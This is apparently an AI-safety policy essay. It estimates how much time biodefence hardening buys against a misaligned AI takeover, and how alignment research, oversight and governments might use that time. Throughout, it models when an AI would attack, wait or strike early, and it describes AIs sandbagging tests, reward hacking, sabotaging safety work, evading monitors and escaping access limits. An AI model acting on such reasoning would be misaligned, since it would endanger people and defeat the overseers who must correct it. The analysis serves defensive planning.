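In most cases, an AI attacks if p, the chance that an attempt made now would succeed, is greater than v, the value to the AI of holding off. The scale for v runs from 0, which is as bad for the AI as a failed attempt, to 1, which is as good as a successful takeover. Biodefence lowers p, but v depends on the AI's situation. It is high if the AI expects a better chance later or already has a lot to lose, and close to zero if the AI expects its developers to delete it soon.

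#### Waiting

Greenblatt thinks the main reason for an AI to wait is that its chances improve as AI controls more of the economy and of the physical means to use force. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of success today and expects an 80% chance in a year if it, or a successor with the same goals, is still in a position to act. If it thinks there is a 75% chance of that, waiting gives it a 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% chance of success, so it waits.

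The delay from hardening depends on what the AI is waiting for. If it would have attacked at the old bar and now waits until it passes the raised one, the formulas give the exact delay. If it would have waited anyway until it was a year of progress past the bar, wherever the bar was, hardening postpones the attack from a later starting point. This makes no difference if the pace of progress is steady. But if the pace starts at 1 and doubles every half-year of progress, the AI would be improving four times as fast by that later point, and a one-year margin would delay the attack by 1.6 months instead of 6.5.

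An AI might also be waiting for something that masks and filters don't affect. Greenblatt describes a world in which the United States and China each build huge AI-run robot armies to keep up with the other, and the robots then seize power. An AI that expected to be given such an army would have little reason to use a pathogen, so hardening would not delay its attempt.

If an AI keeps waiting after it has passed the raised bar, people get more calendar time, but the AI could end it at any moment. By then people would be in what Carlsmith calls the spicy zone, so the extra time should not count as time bought by biodefence. The AI could also use the wait to weaken the defences, for example by giving plausible budgetary reasons not to replace ageing respirators. That would shrink the margin while AI was still crossing it.

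#### Acting early

Greenblatt also lists reasons for an AI to act before its chances are good. Its developers may be about to replace it with a model that has different goals, or another AI may act first. People may finish enough safety research, or become alarmed enough, to close off its options. The AI may also be impatient. Each of these makes waiting less valuable, so the AI might accept poor odds.

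Some attempts would therefore come while AI was still between the old bar and the raised one, and the defences would make most of them fail. Take the slow case with a one-year margin, and suppose there is a 20% chance of an early attempt, which comes halfway through on average and has a 10% chance of success. That gives a 2% chance of losing the remaining six months, which reduces the average time bought by about four days. If a failed attempt also counts as the end of the useful time, the reduction is about five weeks. Even a failed biological attack could kill a great many people.

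An early takeover attempt might even lengthen the delay. Greenblatt hopes to put misaligned AIs in a position where they must either act rashly or let people get useful work out of them, because people could catch rash attempts and learn from them. But he doubts that an attempt that killed nobody would provoke a strong response. Companies might blame a strange training method, or decide that such attempts could only happen at other companies.

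Announcing defences before they are in place could prompt an AI to attack sooner. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of success now and an 80% chance in a year, with even odds that it will still be able to act by then. Waiting gives it a 40% chance overall, so it waits. If a government then announces a programme that will cut next year's chance to 50%, waiting gives it only a 25% chance, and it does better by attacking now. This argument assumes the AI expects the government to deliver on schedule, which may be unrealistic. Still, it is another reason to install the defences well before AI reaches the old bar. If they are already working, the AI's chance is low today as well as next year, so it gains nothing by attacking early.

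#### Deterrence

Vitalik Buterin argues that defences can be worth having without guaranteeing a human victory, because a high probability that an attack would fail even partially is a strong deterrent to an AI that already has a powerful position in the world. In the terms above, such an AI has a high v. If v were 0.7, an attack would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 70%.

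Deterrence could extend the delay beyond what the formulas give. Suppose an AI passes the raised bar when its chance of success reaches 20%, but waits for 70%, which takes another year of progress. In the middle case, a one-year margin buys three months and deterrence adds another three. If the pace of progress instead starts at 1 and doubles with every half-year of progress, the margin buys 6.5 months and deterrence adds 1.6. Carlsmith makes a related point that, among AIs that differ in how much they want power, even a mildly ambitious one might try when the odds are good. Making success less likely therefore also reduces the number of AIs that would try.

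But v can fall suddenly. An AI that had too much to lose from a failed attack can have nothing to lose once its company announces that a new model will replace it. Deterrence also requires that failure have bad consequences for the AI, so people must be able to detect an attack, work out who was responsible and shut the system down. Every kind of attack the AI could make must also be unlikely to succeed. Buterin concedes that his biological countermeasures do not cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things) or mosquito-sized drones, although he doubts that either could produce a sudden, clean victory. He also says that his whole argument becomes more compelling the longer AI takes to arrive. It is safer to treat deterrence as a possible bonus than to add a fixed number of months for it.

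### Why the time may run out unnoticed

A delay is most useful to people who know it has begun. Carlsmith mentions the worry that it will be too hard to tell when AI has entered the period when it is useful but can't yet take over. Nobody can test directly whether an AI could overthrow humanity, so companies and governments must rely on indirect measures, which work worst for the strongest systems.

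METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, is one of the most widely used measures. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models succeeded at almost everything in it. Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise. The central estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With horizons doubling every four months, it takes about fifteen months to get from the bottom of that range to the top, so the uncertainty about this one model was wider than a one-year margin.

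Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts. Even the 71-hour figure had a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

METR has since moved to harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI,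 and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning a takeover would take a lot of this kind of judgement, with no answer key to practise on, so a system could score well on coding tasks while still being far from able to take over. It could also close that gap without its coding score showing it.

A misaligned model could make matters worse by doing badly on purpose. If it recognised that it was being tested, it would have a reason to hide abilities that might lead its developers to restrict it. Cheating leaves a record that a reviewer can find, but a deliberate failure can look exactly like an ordinary one.

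#### What a year of progress leaves out

Measuring the margin in years of progress avoids some arguments about scales but not all of them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because, Lewis says, a small step in score may be a large step in ability, or the reverse. Time horizons have a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that AI gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

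The claim that AI is improving "four times as fast" only makes sense if there is a scale on which the gains can be compared. If the scale is uneven, a fourfold speedup on a benchmark might be a twofold or tenfold speedup in the abilities that matter for a takeover. The formulas still show whether the time bought rises or falls when the pace or the margin changes, but a result of 6.5 months is far less exact than it appears.

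AI may not pass a bar all at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* found that its agents could independently handle 79% of the tasks involved in monitoring training runs, 35% of those in launching them and 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to users. An AI might likewise be ready for some parts of a takeover years before others.

Tests can also make AI look more capable than it is. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work. He says that the length of real research tasks AI can do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, people who rely on the chart may believe that AI has passed the old bar well before it has, and slow down too soon. That mistake is less dangerous than failing to notice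 when AI does pass it, but a few false alarms would make it harder to get anyone to act on a real one.

#### Subtracting the time it takes to find out

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, since staff must set up access, rerun broken tasks and check by hand for cheating. METR also lacks the capacity to test every model. When it updated the page in May 2026, it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In the fast case, a one-year margin lasts 18 days, so a two-week evaluation that began on the day AI passed the old bar would leave four days of that margin.

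Outsiders may also be testing the wrong models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models that it finished training between July and October 2026. Anyone who measured only the public models would have been several months behind.

AI may have crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds without anyone announcing it. The company's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Privately, its central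 estimate was just under 2, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

METR published its review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the report covered. If outsiders learned that AI had passed the old bar with the same delay, they would lose 3.7 months. In the slow case they would have 8.3 of the twelve months left. In the middle and fast cases, which last three months and eighteen days, they would have no time left. If the slow, middle and fast cases are weighted at 50%, 30% and 20%, the average time left after the discovery is 4.1 months instead of 7.0, and there is a 50% chance that none is left.

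This subtraction applies only to plans that begin when someone raises the alarm, because work already under way continues through the delay whether or not people know about the delay. For example, a company that intends to slow down when its AI becomes dangerous would need to know when that happens.

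## What alignment research and oversight can do with the time

Alignment researchers are already at work when AI reaches the capability that would have been enough for takeover before biosecurity hardening, so they can use all of the time that hardening buys. How much they achieve depends on how fast they work, and AI may speed up their research as well as the growth of the danger.

### Converting time into research

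The safety multiplier, a, is how many times faster alignment research is going than it went in 2025 and 2026. A margin of M years buys M ÷ s years when capability climbs at s times that pace, so the research done in that time is

research gained = M × a ÷ s,

measured in years of work at the 2025–26 pace. The table uses a margin of one year.

| Case | Safety research no faster than now (a = 1) | Safety research three times as fast (a = 3) | Safety research keeps up with capability (a = s) |
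|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (s = 1) | 12 months | 36 months | 12 months |
| Middle (s = 4) | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Fast (s = 20) | 18 days | under 2 months | 12 months |

In the last column, a fast takeoff doesn't reduce the amount of safety research, because the time shrinks to a twentieth while the work goes twenty times as fast. If safety research reaches only three times its present speed, the same takeoff reduces a year's worth of research to less than two months' worth. The 36 months in the slow case are possible because AI could speed up safety research more than capability research if a shortage of chips held capability research back. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who have drafted an alignment roadmap for a leading AI company, expect safety research to benefit more than capability research from extra labour, relative to extra computing power.

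The usual reason to expect a to fall behind s is that people have to check the work. Suppose checking takes a share h of today's research time and AI does everything else b times as fast as people do. Then

a = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ b).

If AI does the rest of the work twenty times as fast, in a takeoff that is also twenty times as fast as the 2025–26 pace, a one-year margin gives these results:

| Share of the work that people must do | Safety multiplier | Research gained |
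|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.9 | 1.1 months |
| One third | 2.7 | 1.6 months |
| One tenth | 6.9 | 4.1 months |
| One fiftieth | 14.5 | 8.7 months |

If people must do a third of the work, the multiplier can never pass 3, however good the AI becomes.

Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publicly plan to rely more on AI for safety work as it improves. Having staff check everything the AIs do slows that work down. A company can raise the multiplier by checking less, but it may then give the AIs the power to take over.

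In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen roughly estimate that AI speeds up safety research by a factor of about 3 on average during the period when it makes capability researchers' labour between 3 and 15 times as productive. One version of the estimate raises the capability speed-up to the power of 0.6, which gives a safety research multiplier of 1.9 at the low end and 5.1 at the high end.

But researchers' productivity is not the same as s, because research also needs chips. If fifteen times the labour made AI progress only four times as fast, safety research at 5.1 times its present speed would advance faster than capability, and a one-year margin would yield about 15 months of research. If the 0.6 rule applied to s instead of to labour, the margin would yield 6.9 months in the middle case and 3.6 in the fast one. All these yields are much better than the calendar time alone, but they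 depend on the 0.6 rule, which is a guess.

The rule also makes large margins more useful when progress accelerates. If the pace starts at the 2025–26 rate and doubles with every half-year of progress, a one-year margin lasts 6.5 months and a two-year margin lasts 8.1 months. If safety research speeds up by the 0.6 rule, those margins yield 9.2 and 14.5 months of research. Doubling the margin therefore increases the research by more than half but the time by only a quarter.

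Companies can also give safety research a larger share of their AI labour. This raises the ratio of a to s in two ways, because the labour moved to safety speeds up safety research and no longer speeds up capability. For example, if a company moved enough labour to raise a from 2 to 3 and lower s from 4 to 3, a one-year margin would yield twelve months of research instead of six. A plan to use AI for safety work is hard to judge until the company says what that share will be.

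### What AI agents have done so far

The best results come from problems that a computer can score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of AI agents a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. The score runs from 0, if the larger model does no better than the small one, to 1, if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

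Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also looked for shortcuts, for example by noticing that the most common answer to a maths problem was often right. Wen and colleagues conclude that the scarce skill in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

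In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further and asked agents to repair models directly. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and leaking private information. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours and shared what they found. They never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

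Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. These methods also improved scores on tests that the agents had not been optimising for, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Agents that optimised for only one test, rather than several, did not find methods that generalised.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, each of whom had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

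This comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing how it did, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. On deception, the researchers' ideas closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' methods closed 85%, but Anthropic says the best AI method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests and refining the methods that agents find.

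The experiment that most resembles a takeoff used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

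Sixty hours would fit seven times into the eighteen days that a one-year margin buys in the fast case. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about seven weeks of progress at 15 points a year. Aligning a system across a one-year margin would mean doing so across a 15-point gap. Sonnet 5 might do that in many small steps, with each model aligning the next, but an error in one step could carry through to all later ones. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements last through the heavy training on other tasks that developers give their products.

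### Open-ended research is another matter

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also used Claude Opus 4.8 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, with far worse results. The agents had to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, money for computing and internet access. The human researchers then reviewed each agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

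The agents did all the engineering without help and chose research directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, found little, and presented the weak results as discoveries. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and each left more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

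Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better. The same model succeeded at improving a score and failed at deciding what to measure, so success at the first does not guarantee success at the second.

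OpenAI's figures for its own research fit this pattern. Its agents could do most of the monitoring of training runs alone, but they still needed people for most of the work on the code that serves models to users.

In late 2026, AI agents may therefore make safety researchers much faster at repairing known failures but little faster at deciding which failures to look for. If each kind of work took half of researchers' time, the overall safety multiplier would be below 2, however fast the agents made repairs.

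### Work that nobody can check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the problem goes beyond the weaknesses of current agents. They set sabotage aside and consider an honest AI that makes mistakes people can't see.

A developer about to release a new system needs to estimate how likely it is to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Researchers can't measure this directly by putting a powerful system where it could do serious harm, so they have to judge from substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Experts often get such judgments wrong. In other sciences, later experiments expose the mistake, but an AI developer that wrongly concludes a system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error.

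Human alignment researchers make the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs' errors to be harder to spot, mainly because training rewards work that convinces human reviewers, which leaves the mistakes those reviewers miss. AIs may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, or offer arguments no person can follow. Some signs of this appear in easier tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it coding problems that had no solution.

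Combining evidence is a separate problem. Suppose ten studies each test whether a new model is scheming, and each study always clears an honest model but clears a scheming one half the time. A developer who initially puts the chance of scheming at 50% and sees ten clean results might conclude that it is now 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose the ten studies share an assumption about how models work, and there is a 20% chance that it is wrong. If so, a scheming model passes every study. The chance of scheming after ten clean results is then about 17%, and a hundred more studies of the same kind would leave it there.

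This weakens the case for measuring research in years of work. AI agents could produce ten thousand studies during a three-month delay that all rest on the same assumption, and the developer would have no more reason for confidence than after ten. One study without that assumption would be worth more than all of them. Models from the same training process will probably share many assumptions, and so will people who read the same literature.

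Bowkis and colleagues describe two options. Developers could train AIs on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people can't. To know whether it had, they would need either a good theory of how such skills generalise or a way to check the harder tasks. Developers could also use scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into smaller questions that people can answer, for instance by having two AIs debate a claim until their disagreement comes down to one point. Existing versions of scalable oversight don't work well when pieces of evidence share the same weaknesses.

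Another proposal is to have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people could check properly. A second AI would then try to predict the original findings from the condensed version, to test whether anything important had been lost. If this worked, it would reduce the human share of the work, which matters more for the safety multiplier than making the agents faster.

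Their argument does not show that people would do better without AI's help. In an eighteen-day delay, unaided researchers would get only eighteen days of work done. The practical lesson is to give AI the tasks that can be scored reliably and save human attention for choosing tests and judging the evidence. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, although they are much more optimistic about how much of the problem can be scored reliably.

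### Sabotage

A misaligned AI might do bad safety research on purpose. Greenblatt and Larsen rank this second among the dangers a company faces while it still relies on AI workers, after AIs secretly shaping the goals of their successors. If a misaligned AI expects its successors to run everything anyway, both strategies are more attractive to it than a biological attack.

The usual reply is AI control, which means arranging the work so that an AI can do little damage even if it is trying to. For example, a second AI might read all of the first AI's code before it runs, while a separate program keeps the first AI from accessing the test data. Chen and colleagues used both precautions. After the runs, they had a model check the agents' full records for cheating, and it found confirmed attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope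 of a lucky score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating.

But these agents were cutting corners to score well and were not trying hard to avoid detection. A monitor that catches them might miss a system that tries hard to hide. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having agents work on better control methods, which people can score by testing them against models playing the part of saboteurs.

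Hidden tests limit sabotage on scored problems, because an agent that holds back scores lower than other agents or earlier models. Open-ended work often has no score to compare, so a deliberate error is as hard to spot as an honest one. Sabotage therefore mainly harms open-ended work. It would also require people to do a larger share of the work, since they could no longer assume that mistakes are accidental.

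### What Greenblatt and Larsen would do with a short lead

The third objection is that there won't be enough time for any of this. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current trajectory won't provide it. Nobody knows how much time would be enough. If alignment needed five more years of research at the present pace, a one-year margin would suffice only if safety research advanced five times as fast as capability.

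Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is for a company that takes the danger seriously and leads its competitors by one to twelve months. They call it a very rough draft and say a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it.

The company would keep improving its AI until it reached the handover level, where AI systems are capable enough that the company could hand over both AI development and safety research to them, provided they are also aligned. It would then pause and spend most of its lead on safety. Larsen gives an 80% range of 5 to 100 times for how much AI would be speeding up AI research at that point, so nobody could pick the moment precisely in advance.

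The roadmap leaves its reasons for waiting until then partly implicit, but they are fairly clear. A more capable AI speeds up safety research more, and it is closer to the systems that people need to understand, so a month of pause is worth more later than earlier. This stops being true past the handover level, where people's ability to understand and check the work would limit progress and a smarter AI would only be more dangerous. The plan assumes that the danger is fairly low up to that level as long as the company's control measures work. If they stop working sooner, or if the company has a long lead, it should pause earlier.

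This is the same trade-off as in Carlsmith's sweet spot, and biodefence could make the plan safer by keeping takeover out of reach until AI gets to the handover level. Greenblatt and Larsen consider biodefence less important here than in situations with more time, because the company will soon hand over to AI far more capable than people, though they would still have AI do the easy parts. Their reason holds for the period after a bad handover, when masks would not restrain the AI systems. But people most need the current AIs to be unable to take over during the pause itself, and respirators already in storage would help with that.

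During the pause, the company would try to make its AIs trustworthy and good at safety work that is hard to check. Much of the effort would go into three tasks.

1. Researchers would look for scheming, largely by studying models that resemble schemers. Some would be models they had caught misbehaving, some would be models they had trained to act like schemers, and some would share only one relevant feature. Results from these might not carry over to a real schemer.
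2. They would build tests of hard-to-check work. An AI could try to rediscover research that nobody has published, or design a rocket without testing any parts, after which engineers would build it and see whether it flies.
3. They would train the AI against some of these tests while keeping others, of a different kind, to see whether the improvement was real.

When the tests looked good enough, the company would deliberately hand over responsibility while it still had some of its lead left for the AIs to use. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that real companies will behave this way. They expect companies to push capability past the handover level too quickly, and to lose control gradually as their staff become too slow to follow what is happening.

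During a pause, s is zero for the company that pauses, so the research done is a times the length of the pause. Three months at a = 5 would yield fifteen months of research, five times as much as a one-year margin at the same a in the fast case. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted plans by the time that political will might provide. He imagined ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years with determined action by the US government, and two to nine months with only a responsible leading company. At a = 3, these periods would yield thirty years, three to nine years, and six to twenty-seven months of present-day research.

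A playbook from Redwood Research for an imaginary developer called Magma takes a similar approach. Two of its end points are a long coordinated pause and AI automating both development and safety work, so that Magma's technical staff can retire. Safety research has to succeed before the staff retire, because none of them would be there afterward to notice if it had failed.

### Oversight in weeks, months and years

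Oversight means checking what AI systems do and stopping them when necessary. It includes auditing models by testing how they behave in difficult situations, monitoring their ordinary work, and using interpretability to try to understand what is going on inside them. These methods take very different amounts of time, and faster AI can't shorten all of it.

Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and that researchers might need many long runs to see them. Suppose a serious experiment takes three days and researchers need each result before they can design the next.

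| Delay | Experiments in a row | Work that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 6 | Existing audits and monitors, repairs to known failures |
| 3 months | 30 | New tests for new failures, trials of control measures, expert review of AI research |
| 12 months | 120 | Several rounds of all of these, some progress on theory and interpretability |

More chips would allow more experiments at once but would not lengthen the row.

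In a few weeks, people can mostly only use tools that already exist, but this may be more useful than it sounds. Agents have repaired known failures in two or three days, and a monitor can read more than a thousand research records far faster than people can. A company that caught its AI misbehaving could use those weeks to review where it has deployed the model, tighten its controls and keep records good enough to convince outsiders that the incident was real. But a company that only began building its monitoring at the start of the eighteen days would probably not finish before they ended.

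With months available, people can build tests they lack. Some dangerous behaviours have no benchmark yet, because they are new or because weaker models showed them too rarely to bother with, so agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues needed three to five benchmarks for each failure and checked them extensively before use. Experts can also review work at a useful scale. Kirgis and colleagues' method takes six days of an agent's time and then days of reviewing for each paper, which is why they managed only two papers. A company could also run the exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose, in which one team uses an AI to plant errors in a body of research and another tries to find them.

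The deepest problems probably need years. A theory of how trained skills carry over to new situations, or a form of scalable oversight that still works when errors are shared, would answer the main objection to automated alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress, despite considerable effort, on getting AIs to do hard-to-check work reliably. Interpretability might eventually show what a model is aiming for without relying on its behaviour. But in the scenario Greenblatt and Larsen consider typical, interpretability has produced little beyond some useful additions to behavioural tests by the time AI is automating research. A one-year margin might not be enough to change that even in the slow case, though a safety multiplier of 3 would make a change more likely.

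Models currently write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, which greatly helps monitoring. Anthropic reports that when Opus 4.8 misbehaves, the attempt still tends to appear in that reasoning, so it believes its monitor caught most of the agents' cheating. The company adds that this may not hold for future models and calls it critical to keep them easy to monitor. Greenblatt and Larsen assume that by the time of their pause, models will do some of their thinking in an internal form that people can't read, and that tools for translating it will be poor.

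If models' reasoning becomes unreadable, the same eighteen days or three months would allow much less oversight, because people would have only the models' behaviour to work from. Developers can decide now to keep the reasoning readable, and that decision would take effect before AI reached the old bar. Repairing the loss afterwards could take years of interpretability research.

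## What companies and governments can do with the time

AI can speed up alignment research, but an agreement between companies or countries depends on a few people changing their minds, and a president has the same number of hours in a week however capable AI becomes. Companies and governments therefore have to measure the delay from biosecurity hardening in calendar time. A margin of one year of progress gives them about 18 days in the fast case, three months in the middle case and twelve months in the slow case.

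### Why agreements speed up so little

In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said that even if AIs think a hundred times as fast as people, social progress is "limited by the humans who are only thinking at 1x speed". He still expects some speed-up, because those humans will have huge numbers of fast AI assistants to talk to.

But AI assistants can take over only part of the work of reaching an agreement. If meeting, persuading and voting take 80% of the time, and AI does the rest, such as drafting and translating, twenty times as fast, the whole process goes only 1.2 times as fast. In 18 days, negotiators could then do what takes about 22 days today. The 80% is a guess, but even at 60% the process would go only 1.6 times as fast.

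Laws add further delay because regulators have to write rules and companies get time to comply. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, whose work is one reason those institutions have to move faster.

### How quickly people moved in 2026

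On 20 July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, 29 days later, it announced a pause in some of its training, though the pause may have started earlier. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety.

OpenAI's next response was quicker. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (September 2026). By 25 September OpenAI had paused most other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer, which would make the response much slower than five days. On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an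 update to its flagship model, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A single company can act this fast because its chief executive can order it to. According to Dawn, Anthropic said in June that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was in front. An industry-wide pause would need several well-funded companies to agree on what should start it, what should end it and who should oversee it.

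More than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for help with that problem in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI research. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, cannot be enforced in court, and does not include the effort the employees requested. Other events that September, including OpenAI's second pause, may have influenced the accord more than the letter did.

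Legislation took longer. Illinois enacted its audit law, SB 315, in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028. Members of Congress had a draft federal bill in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei was still proposing principles for a federal bill.

Governments can act much faster when they already have the legal power. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it to have similar capabilities. Those controls kept the models from users even though the rules weren't written to deal with a misaligned AI.

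#### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China also took a quick first step. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue, according to the government statements printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

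Progress since then has been modest. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. China's foreign ministry promised an action plan for the wider relationship but gave no details or timeline, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.

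The table lists these steps by how long they took. It also includes Anthropic's promise in September to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the evaluators had started.

| Step | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days |
| US–China agreement to set up an incident channel | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days |
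| OpenAI's first pause | 20 July | 18 August | up to 29 days |
| Employees' letter to voluntary accord | 28 July | 29 September | 63 days |
| Evaluators at work inside Anthropic | 12 September | 30 November | up to 79 days |
| First audits under the Illinois law | July 2026 | 2028 | at least 17 months |

### Treaties after a nuclear scare

The Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to set up a hotline on 20 June 1963, almost eight months later. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, 281 days after the crisis ended, and it came into force 66 days later, on 10 October.

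The Cold War hotline agreement settled the technical details of a working link, whereas the September 2026 announcement said only that the two countries would establish a channel. The test ban covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. The negotiators left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections. A dangerous training run inside a data centre is harder to detect from outside than a nuclear explosion, so an AI treaty would have to deal with inspections from the start.

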